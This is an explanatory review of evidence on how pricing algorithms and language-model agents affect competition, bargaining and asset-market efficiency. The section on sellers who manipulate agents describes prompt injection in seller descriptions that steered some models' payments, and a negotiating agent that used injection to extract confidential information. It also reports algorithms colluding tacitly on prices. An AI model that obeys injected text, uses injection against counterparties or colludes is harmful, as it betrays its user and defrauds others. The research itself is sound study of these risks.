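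Comparing sellers with and without messages isolates the effect of talking, so it can't detect collusion through prices alone and doesn't answer the objection. Removing the agents' memory may not be enough either. Calvano and colleagues' programs competed once their memory was removed, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders kept their bids low without memory. Researchers should also force one agent to undercut and check whether the others retaliate, whether prices recover, and whether the cut would have been profitable.

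### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence is from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, margins in places with two competing stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

A rise in margins that appears only when both stations have the software suggests weaker competition between them. If the software had raised margins in some other way, such as by tracking demand more closely, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too.

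The evidence from stations that adopted pricing software doesn't establish how competition weakened. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so outsiders can't rerun it or force a price cut as researchers do in a simulation. Stations also choose when to adopt the software, and two neighbours may adopt it for a shared reason that also affects their margins. Algorithms can also raise prices without collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some of them adopted faster pricing technology.

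Higher margins are also a poor measure of lost surplus. Drivers who need to get to work will mostly pay a few cents more per litre and buy about the same amount, so most of the increase is probably a transfer from drivers to stations.

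## Marketplaces where agents search and bargain for their users

In the experiments so far, researchers usually told each agent what a good was worth. An agent that shops for a real person has to find out what the person wants, find someone to trade with, and agree on terms. Three recent trials cover parts of this process. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran two with its own employees. Microsoft researchers ran the third as a simulation.

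### Wrong preferences, missed matches and failed bargaining

A market can lose surplus at each of these steps. Suppose four second-hand items come up for sale:

| Item | Best buyer's value | Seller's cost | Possible surplus | What happens | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | $50 | $20 | $30 | The best buyer gets it | $0 |
| Snowboard | $90 | $50 | $40 | An agent buys it for someone who already owns one and values a second at $60 | $30 |
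| Lamp | $30 | $10 | $20 | No interested buyer's agent finds the listing | $20 |
| Chair | $25 | $15 | $10 | Two agents haggle and give up | $10 |

The market realises $40 of a possible $100. Errors about users' preferences cost $30, a missed match costs $20 and failed bargaining costs $10. Each problem needs a different remedy. A longer interview might have prevented the snowboard purchase but would not have helped with the chair.

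Wrong preferences and missed matches can be hard to separate. If an agent skips a listing because it has misjudged its user's taste, the loss could count as either.

### Better agents got better prices

Anthropic ran the first trial, Project Deal, in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee got $100 to spend. The employees' agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without checking back with them.

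Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

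The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |

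The median price was $12, so these are sizeable differences. The average participant in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, and someone who made that many deals through Haiku would have been about $14 worse off than with Opus. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better opportunities.

In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent acting for the same owner sold it to the same buyer for $38. The $27 difference is purely a transfer between buyer and seller. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel, and the estimated price changes by only 23 cents. Each user therefore has a reason to want the better agent, even though prices stay roughly the same if everyone gets one.

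The two extra deals look more like a gain in efficiency, but Opus agents may have taken deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, 186 of them in the real market. The other three averaged about 199 each, so there is no sign that weaker agents reduced trade overall. This evidence is weak because one of those three markets, like the real one, used only Opus agents.

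### Why Project Deal can't measure efficiency

To calculate efficiency, Anthropic would have needed to know what each item was worth to every potential buyer. With more than 500 items and 68 potential buyers for each, that is at least 34,000 valuations. Sellers stated their lowest acceptable prices, but buyers described what they were looking for before any listings existed.

About two thirds of the items in the real market didn't sell. Some were probably missed matches or failed negotiations. Others must have been things nobody else wanted, as is common with used goods, and leaving those unsold lost no surplus. The sales records don't show which items belong to which group.

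A survey was the closest thing to a measure of value. Participants ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which market was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from unfair to one side to unfair to the other, with 4 as the midpoint. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06.

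Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but 28 people are too few to settle much about the rankings. If 61% of people prefer what Opus gets them, as in this sample, a test of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. People may also have cared more about which goods they got than about a few dollars on the price.

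An agent's instructions seemed to matter less than its model. Agents told to bargain aggressively didn't pay less when buying, and they weren't significantly more likely to sell. They sold items for about $6 more, but the users they sold for had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant.

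One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately, but he presumably didn't need a second one. A mistake like this wouldn't show up in the price or the number of deals.

### Scoring agents against their users' own rankings

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled trial that could detect such mistakes. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, which let the researchers check how well each agent understood its user.

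The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. That is much closer to guessing than to full agreement, though Anthropic calls it surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

By a rough calculation, an agent that picked one of the ten books for its user would improve on a random pick by about a third as much as the user would by choosing personally. This assumes that users' tastes and agents' estimates both follow a bell curve, in which case agreement on 61% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. In a market the agent also has to compete for the book, but even perfect trading wouldn't make up for its limited knowledge of the user's tastes.

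This fits Anthropic's main finding that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about their users. So of the three kinds of loss, wrong preferences mattered most. They may matter less for other goods. Taste in books is hard to convey in five minutes, but someone who wants a particular model of phone can say so in one sentence. A book swap also has far fewer items to search than a large online marketplace, so agents have fewer chances to miss a match.

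Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, but agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a *Financial Times* report. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that ranked lower on their users' lists so that every agent could get one.

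Those concessions don't fit neatly into the three kinds of loss. Suppose an agent could get its user's favourite book but takes the fourth choice, and someone else gets a book instead of nothing. The group may well be better off, even though the agent gave up something its user wanted. Whether total value rose depends on how much more the user liked the favourite than the fourth choice, which a ranking doesn't show. Some users would have approved, particularly among colleagues, but others might object to an agent giving up their favourite without asking.

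### Finding the right business

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied how agents search for a trading partner. Language models acted for both customers and businesses in a simulated market for restaurant meals or contractors' services. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or outdoor seating. The customer's agent received the full request, so mistakes about what the customer wanted played almost no part. The agent still had to find suitable businesses and ask them about prices and extras.

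The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

Customer's gain = V × F − P

V is the value of having the request met and is set at twice the average price of the requested items. P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. If a meal costs $12 on average, V is $24. A restaurant that meets the request and charges $12 gives the customer a gain of $12, while one that charges the same but lacks the requested outdoor seating gives a loss of $12.

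Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and leaves out what the businesses earn, so a fall in it can be mostly lost surplus or mostly surplus transferred to businesses. If an agent pays $14 for a suitable meal when another restaurant would have charged $10, the customer loses $4 and a restaurant gets it. The market is just as efficient as long as the two restaurants have the same costs. If the agent instead picks a restaurant without the outdoor seating, $24 of value is lost.

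Bansal and colleagues compared two kinds of search. In the realistic version, agents wrote their own queries and browsed pages of ten results that matched on menu items. In the perfect version, they received the three businesses that suited the customer best. The researchers also calculated what customers would gain from several simple rules, with these results:

- With realistic search, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all did better than buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, ignoring extras.
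- With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They also did better than choosing at random among businesses that met the whole request.

These models could therefore question businesses and choose between them quite well when the search results included the right ones. The drop in welfare from perfect to realistic search measures missed matches fairly directly, though it also reflects customers who found a suitable business but paid more than necessary.

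When the number of search results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Customers will gain little from the much easier search that Shahidi and colleagues forecast if agents choose worse when they have more options.

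### Taking the first offer

One reason may be that agents rarely waited for a second offer. They accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Even GPT-4.1, the model most likely to wait, accepted the first offer from a contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their products or cutting their prices.

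Agents in Struski and colleagues' double auction had the opposite problem, holding out for a better price until the round ended. The settings differ in many ways, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that language models have no general tendency to be too patient or too hasty.

The acceptance rates alone don't show that the agents made a mistake. In a companion test of whether agents favoured businesses at the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If the offers here were identical too, accepting the first one saved time without leaving the customer worse off. When offers differ, accepting the first can lose the customer money. Suppose three suitable restaurants each set a price at random between $10 and $14. The first offer costs $12 on average and the cheapest of the three costs $11, so an agent that always accepts the first offer loses its user an average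 of a dollar, which goes to a restaurant. With 100 search results, many early offers come from businesses that don't meet the request at all. Accepting one of those wastes surplus, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this is why longer lists did so much damage.

The most recent models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and newer ones may no longer have this problem. Swarms, a maker of agent software, describes tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in a different simulated marketplace, where better general reasoning didn't reliably lead to better market behaviour. That is a vendor's summary of someone else's research, and the tests didn't repeat the first-offer experiment. Still, it is a reason to rerun Microsoft Research's simulation, *Magentic Marketplace*, whose code is public, before assuming that the problem has gone away. Gagan Bansal's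 talk on the simulation presents the failures seen in it as a reason to train agents specifically in social reasoning.

### Sellers who manipulate agents

Businesses in the simulation could also lie in their descriptions. Bansal and colleagues tried fake awards, invented customer reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried prompt injection, in which a description contains hidden text that an agent may mistake for an instruction from its own operator. One version was an instruction to always choose a particular restaurant, and a stronger one was a claim that an emergency had closed that restaurant's competitors.

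Manipulation had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it, although the emergency message had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often sent every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also influenced the two small models.

If a business that tricks an agent is as good as its rivals, the trick only moves money from honest businesses to dishonest ones. If the business doesn't meet the customer's needs, the market loses surplus, as it does when an agent misses a match. Agents that resist one set of tricks may not resist others, since real sellers would keep looking for text that fools them.

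Agents may come up with such tricks themselves. 凤凰网 describes more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, over employment contracts, rental contracts and other matters. In one of them, an agent used prompt injection to try to extract confidential information from the other side. A seller's agent that learned the most a buyer would pay this way could take nearly all the surplus, and the trade would still happen.

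### What trades between colleagues leave out

The participants in Project Deal were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and had probably used Claude far more than most people. They would meet their trading partners again at work, and one told Claude that he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". They had little reason to lie about the condition of what they were selling. Anthropic notes that the market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial. Strangers and companies would bargain harder, and some would cheat, so Project Deal probably understates both how often bargaining fails and how much a weak agent can harm its user.

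The stakes were also low. Someone who ends up with a disappointing book loses little, and may not bother to describe their tastes carefully. Someone buying a house would spend more than ten minutes explaining what they want, which should reduce mistakes about their preferences, but each remaining mistake would cost far more. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for a service like this, but they had been trading with $100 that Anthropic gave them.

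None of the three trials measures failed bargaining well. Project Deal's agents haggled over prices, but the users' true values are unknown, so no one can tell whether agents that failed to agree missed a good deal or were right to refuse. The controlled tests by Erdogan and colleagues are better evidence on this because the researchers knew both sides' values.

Researchers could measure all three losses by running one market several times. They would first collect each user's own valuations and let the agents trade after an ordinary interview. In a second run, they would give the agents those valuations, and any improvement would show the loss from wrong preferences. In a third, they would also tell each agent which partner to approach, and any further improvement would show the loss from missed matches. Any surplus still missing would be due to failed bargaining. Project Swap's trading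 floors would suit this fairly well, since Anthropic already has users' rankings and can re-run the markets cheaply. However, it would need money values instead of rankings to calculate a surplus.

Letting agents consult their users during a negotiation might prevent some mistakes. In one case, asking "Do you already own a snowboard?" would have prevented the mistake. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is considering how often agents should check in, and how suspicious they should be of the agents they deal with. Each question takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so for a $12 purchase it may be best to ask none.

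## Automated trading in asset markets

Programs were trading on stock and futures exchanges well before language models existed, so these markets offer a long record of automated trading with real money. Judging these markets also requires a second measure of success, because a share pays the same dividends to anyone who owns it, whereas Smith gave each of his buyers a card with a different value. Much of the trade in shares happens because people disagree about what those dividends will be worth.

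### Accurate prices and worthwhile trades

If a share is worth $60 to anyone who holds it and one investor sells it to another for $300, the buyer loses $240 and the seller gains $240. Total surplus stays the same, so allocative efficiency is unaffected even though the price is five times the share's value. Price efficiency captures the mispricing because it compares the price with the asset's known value.

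Worthwhile trades can also fail to happen when prices are accurate. An owner who needs cash might accept $59 for the same share, and someone saving for a pension might pay $61. If the best standing bid is $58 and the best ask is $62, their midpoint is $60, exactly the share's value. But if both investors deal only at standing prices, neither trades, and they miss the $2 surplus from trading with each other.

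A wrong price can also do damage outside the market. Companies raise money by selling shares, so an overpriced company may raise too much and spend it on projects worth less than they cost. Traders' profits don't reflect that loss.

### Racing to reach a stale price

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that fast trading firms had taken over most market making by the late 2000s. A market maker posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and earns the spread between them. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so being first is valuable, even by a few millionths of a second.

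Say a market maker offers to buy a share at $9.99 and to sell it at $10.01. The price of a related investment then jumps, and everyone watching can see that the share is now worth $10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its $10.01 offer, while five rivals send orders to buy at that price. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival makes 4 cents a share at the market maker's expense, although it knew nothing that the market maker didn't. If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker loses the race five times out of six.

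The market maker has to recover its losses to rivals from ordinary investors, who pay it 1 cent a share in this example. With ten ordinary trades for every three jumps, and all trades the same size, it earns 10 cents from ordinary trades and loses 3 × 5/6 × 4 = 10 cents to its rivals, so the entire spread goes to covering those losses.

Picking off a stale price transfers money from one firm to another, but surplus is lost when wider spreads deter worthwhile trades and when firms spend money on speed advantages that mostly cancel out. Aldridge compares this spending to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm that stays slow loses to faster rivals, but none gains an advantage when every firm pays for speed.

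Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the rules of continuous trading for the race among firms to trade fastest. They find that two prices can move together over periods people can perceive but not over much shorter ones, because one moves slightly before the other. This gap lets the fastest firm profit from public information. Faster computers shorten the gap but don't remove the advantage of being first.

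Measuring the races requires data on the losers as well as the winners, but ordinary trading records leave out failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* by using the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange. Their sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015 (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*).

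For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute in each share. The most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest permitted price step, but the sums added up:

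- Races accounted for roughly a third of the effective spread, a measure of what investors pay to trade immediately.
- They acted like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade.
- Removing them would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17%.
- Worldwide, about $5 billion a year was at stake in share trading.

The worldwide figure is the least certain, since it extrapolates from one exchange in 2015 to markets with different rules and firms. The tax is tiny for an individual investor and probably deters few trades, so most of the waste may be in what firms spend on speed.

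### Did automation make trading cheaper?

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises the wider dispute over fast trading. Defenders argue that it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in, while critics worry that it makes them unstable and favours firms that can afford the equipment.

Defenders of algorithmic trading have good evidence on spreads. Aldridge cites a 2011 study by Terrence Hendershott and colleagues, which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made posted prices more informative. A 2014 study by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that fast traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. Both kinds of trading make prices more efficient.

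These findings are compatible with those from London. Hendershott's work concerns the effect of more automation, while Aquilina and colleagues estimate how much cheaper automated trading would be without the races. Automated trading can cost less than trading with human market makers did and still cost more than it would under better rules.

### The 2010 Flash Crash

Average spreads are a poor guide to what happens when market makers stop trading. Within about half an hour on 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices plunged and then recovered most of the fall.

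In a joint report that September, the US securities and futures regulators traced the start of the fall to one large investor's program for selling stock-index futures. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were holding on to the contracts.

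Aldridge summarises later research by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but amplified it as liquidity disappeared. The automated selling program probably served its principal poorly, because a seller who ignores the price can end up selling at very bad prices. The high-frequency traders, also automated, may have been acting sensibly in their own interest when they cut their positions, even though this left the market with few buyers.

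Much of the money lost that afternoon went to whoever bought at the lowest prices. The crash was mainly a failure of price efficiency, and it lasted minutes. It also shows that it can be dangerous for a program to follow a quantity that other programs can inflate.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then clear them together, as in a one-shot double auction. They suggested an interval of one second in their 2013 draft and a tenth of a second in the published version.

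With an auction every tenth of a second, the market maker from the earlier example usually has time to cancel the stale $10.01 offer before the next auction. A rival that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the interval, which happens about one time in a thousand. Even then, the five rivals all want the same shares, so they compete on price instead of speed. They bid against each other until the price approaches $10.05, and the market maker loses almost nothing.

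Batching is a rule change designed for software, since no person could notice the difference. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argue that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast. They also expect batching to leave more orders waiting at each price, which should make small flash crashes less likely.

The drawback is delay, because no trade can reveal new information between auctions. Aldridge cites a model by Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu, in which the best interval depends on how news arrives. If news comes on a schedule, auctions should match that schedule. If news comes at unpredictable times, auctions should be far more frequent than the news, so that traders can respond promptly.

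In Aldridge's own simulation, however, continuous trading with a visible order book produced 52% more welfare than batch auctions, partly because urgent traders had to wait half an interval on average. The loss from waiting depends on how much the delay harms traders. With auctions every tenth of a second, the average wait would be a twentieth of a second, which should matter very little to an investor who isn't racing to trade ahead of others.

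Real exchanges have tried versions of the idea, though with important differences:

- **Taiwan** held auctions every 25 seconds, then shortened the interval to 5 seconds between 2010 and 2014. Market quality improved overall, but the effects on price efficiency were mixed. In 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading. Liquidity and price efficiency then improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, while the efficiency gain for large ones was marginal. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more.
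- **In Europe**, exchanges such as Cboe Europe run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in them were tied to prices set elsewhere.
- **In the United States**, the exchange IEX kept continuous trading but delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second.

Aldridge treats the evidence from Taiwan and Europe as a reason not to replace continuous trading altogether. The evidence does support caution, but neither case tests what Budish and colleagues propose, a market that relies entirely on auctions every tenth of a second. Taiwan's shortest interval was 50 times as long, and the European auctions can take prices from a continuous market that runs alongside them.

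### Bubbles with language models and with people

Language models are too slow for these races, but they could affect price efficiency by misjudging what assets are worth. Researchers have tested this with assets whose value is easy to calculate.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a market in which each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is therefore always worth 14, because 14 in cash earns 0.7 per period, the same as the average dividend.

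Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each. The table shows how much prices typically differed from 14, calculated from their reported mean squared errors.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| All six models together | 2.4 |
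| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People | 20.7 |

All six models priced the asset far better than people did. The figure for people uses the average price across their markets, which smooths out differences between groups, so individual human markets were probably even further off. The models made different mistakes. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash, prices in GPT-3.5's markets rose without falling back, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded below 14 before recovering.

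Other experiments replace trading with forecasting. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 predict the next price for 50 periods and earn money for accuracy. A formula turned their predictions into the actual price, with a little random noise:

Price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

In one version of the market, high forecasts led to high prices, as in speculative markets, where people who expect higher prices buy and push prices up. The price settled at 60 if everyone predicted 60, but if everyone predicted 81, it came out at about 80, so a bad forecast looked nearly right. In a second version, high forecasts led to low prices, as when farmers who expect a good price plant too much. A forecast of 81 then produced a price of about 40, and the forecasters quickly found out they were wrong.

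People in earlier experiments followed trends in the speculative version. After a price rise of 3, the average person added about 2 to their forecast. GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people did, and GPT-3.5 followed them more strongly. Prices in the GPT-3.5 markets rose and fell in large, slow swings, while prices in the GPT-4 markets soon settled slightly above 60. Forecasting strategies varied less among agents running either model than among people.

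GPT-4 converged when it was given three or more of its own past answers, but not when it was given only the most recent one. It had the full price history in every case. The same model can therefore produce a stable or an unstable market, depending on its setup.

### Models that produce larger bubbles

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a harder forecasting market. The asset was again worth 60, but agents had to predict two periods ahead. Forecasts could not exceed 1,000, and agents learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it. Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

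| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 240% | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 617% | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 608% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 325% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 212% | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 142% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 6 | 26% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 6 | 1% | – |
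| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 | 0% | – |

Ten of the 15 models never produced a bubble. Three of the other five overpriced the asset by more than people did on average, and their bubbles took longer to deflate. So the reassuring results from Henning and colleagues don't hold for language models in general.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, because weaker models don't extrapolate a trend aggressively enough and stronger ones work out that the asset is worth 60. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning, which supports the claim about weaker models.

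The models that priced the asset best might do less well with an unfamiliar asset whose value nobody can calculate. In the experiment, an agent can find the value by dividing the dividend of 3 by the interest rate of 5%, but no real share is that easy to value. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, o3 and GPT-4.1 also recognised the experiment when asked about it. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this recognition explains their main results, since no model could give the height of the human bubbles and none reproduced the human prices exactly.

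### What happens when models are mixed

A real market would contain many different models. Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of their six models into one market. Prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs, and the third produced a bubble with a lower peak than is typical when people trade.

Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with one agent from each of six models. Only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but 52% of the mixed markets had a bubble. Some mixed markets were calm for the first 25 periods and became volatile later.

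The two most capable models in the mix, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, started to follow the trend instead of holding the price down. The price rose above about 655, which would have been impossible if both had kept predicting 60. Following the trend was sensible for their principals, because a forecaster earns nothing for predicting 60 when the price is 500.

In each test, one capable agent traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the others would predict, and earned 536 per period against their 388. GPT-5 mini moved more cautiously towards the trend and earned 320, while the copies earned 406. GPT-5 mini slowed the bubbles down, while Gemini 3 Flash made them rise and burst faster.

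Saxena and colleagues consider Gemini's effect harmful because it increased volatility. But prices may be wrong for less time if a bubble bursts sooner, so higher volatility doesn't necessarily mean less efficient prices.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices in a simulated market tracked an asset's value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. The models' agreement helped because their information was accurate. If they all had the same wrong information, they would presumably push the price away from the asset's value just as effectively.

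*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders have human-like biases and that corrective instructions made bubbles significantly smaller. It isn't clear who would use such instructions, because the results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that an agent can earn more by following a bubble than by ignoring it.

None of the forecasting experiments can measure allocative efficiency, because no assets change hands. They are evidence about prices only.

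### Speculators that hold back what they know

Prices can also be wrong when traders know an asset's value and avoid revealing it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using learning programs as the informed speculators.

To see the incentive, suppose two speculators both learn that a share is worth $6 more than its current price. The price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy in total.

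| Behaviour | Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 2,000 | $4 | $4,000 |
| Acting as a cartel | 1,500 | $3 | $4,500 |

When the two traders compete, the price moves two thirds of the way to the share's true value. If they form a cartel, it moves only halfway and they earn more. Each could earn even more by secretly buying 2,250 shares while the other keeps to 1,500, so the cartel is hard to sustain.

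Dou and colleagues' programs often sustained collusion without communicating. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that this happened in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the programs learned that a large price movement would lead the others to trade aggressively, which punished any program that stopped colluding. Goldstein calls this "artificial intelligence". When there was a lot, aggressive trading sometimes failed through bad luck, and the programs dropped it too readily, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Collusion did not emerge at intermediate levels of random trading.

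Both kinds of collusion made prices less informative and reduced liquidity. The speculators' extra profit is largely a transfer from the people they trade with, but the less accurate price affects everyone who relies on it.

In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the same researchers then gave the programs the ability to plan, in a market that also includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has been rising. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $60 to $66. The speculators buy together and push the price to $72, and the feedback investors keep buying as it rises. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to $66.

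Such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If someone sells so early that no bubble forms, the others have little chance to punish them. When feedback trading was strong, the planning programs still learned to collude this way without communicating, and the market became much more fragile.

That condition makes the language-model experiments more worrying. Agents that follow trends, as GPT-4 and Qwen3-14B did, could act as the feedback investors and lose their principals' money to traders that plan better.

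These simulations are better evidence that such behaviour is possible than that it is common. Goldstein argues that they are credible guides to real markets because a program can't distinguish a laboratory from an exchange. That may be true, but a real exchange has many more participants, who come and go, and Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs lost most of their collusive profit when they faced new rivals.

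Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, expects AI agents to cause trouble even if they don't collude. If agents understand how people think but people can't understand the agents, people will find it harder to tell what a price means. He suggests keeping some markets separate so that people have a fallback. The argument is theoretical and would be hard to test until agents do much more of the trading.

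### Language-model agents in real markets in 2026

Nobody outside the trading firms knows how much language models trade on the main exchanges. Goldstein notes that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. Human traders interviewed by Risk.net in November 2026 thought that agents were still some way from replacing them, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). These traders have an obvious interest in being hard to replace, but no public evidence contradicts them.

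The best-documented agents trade cryptocurrency. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two systems their own company ran. In the first, 3,505 accounts, all using the same Qwen model, traded 12 memecoins for 21 days in February and March. They traded about $20 million of real money, and 16% of the accounts finished with a profit. Each trade had a 2.3% fee, which would have made frequent trading costly for anyone.

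The second system traded contracts on the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets from June to August, with around 100 agents active at a time. Most agents traded with pretend money at live prices, so their trades could not affect the market. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human customers on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

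Many of the losses occurred because the agents managed risk poorly. They typically borrowed enough to hold positions five times the size of their stake, in both calm and volatile markets. Losses forced them out of 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets and about 4% in the most volatile ones. Most of these closures followed the platform's own simulated rules, which allowed larger losses before closing a position than the real exchange would have, so the true risk was probably higher. This is mainly a failure to serve the agents' principals. It is weak evidence about price efficiency, particularly for memecoins, which pay no dividends and have no agreed value to compare with the price.

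The evidence on copying is more relevant to other markets. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in the first system bought the same coin within an hour. Their shared model may not be the only cause, because they also saw the same market and their owners may have wanted the same coin.

Barton and colleagues found a clearer cause in the second system, where agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. The agents bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which was similar but not on the list. Agents built on different models could still make the same mistake if they all read the same list.

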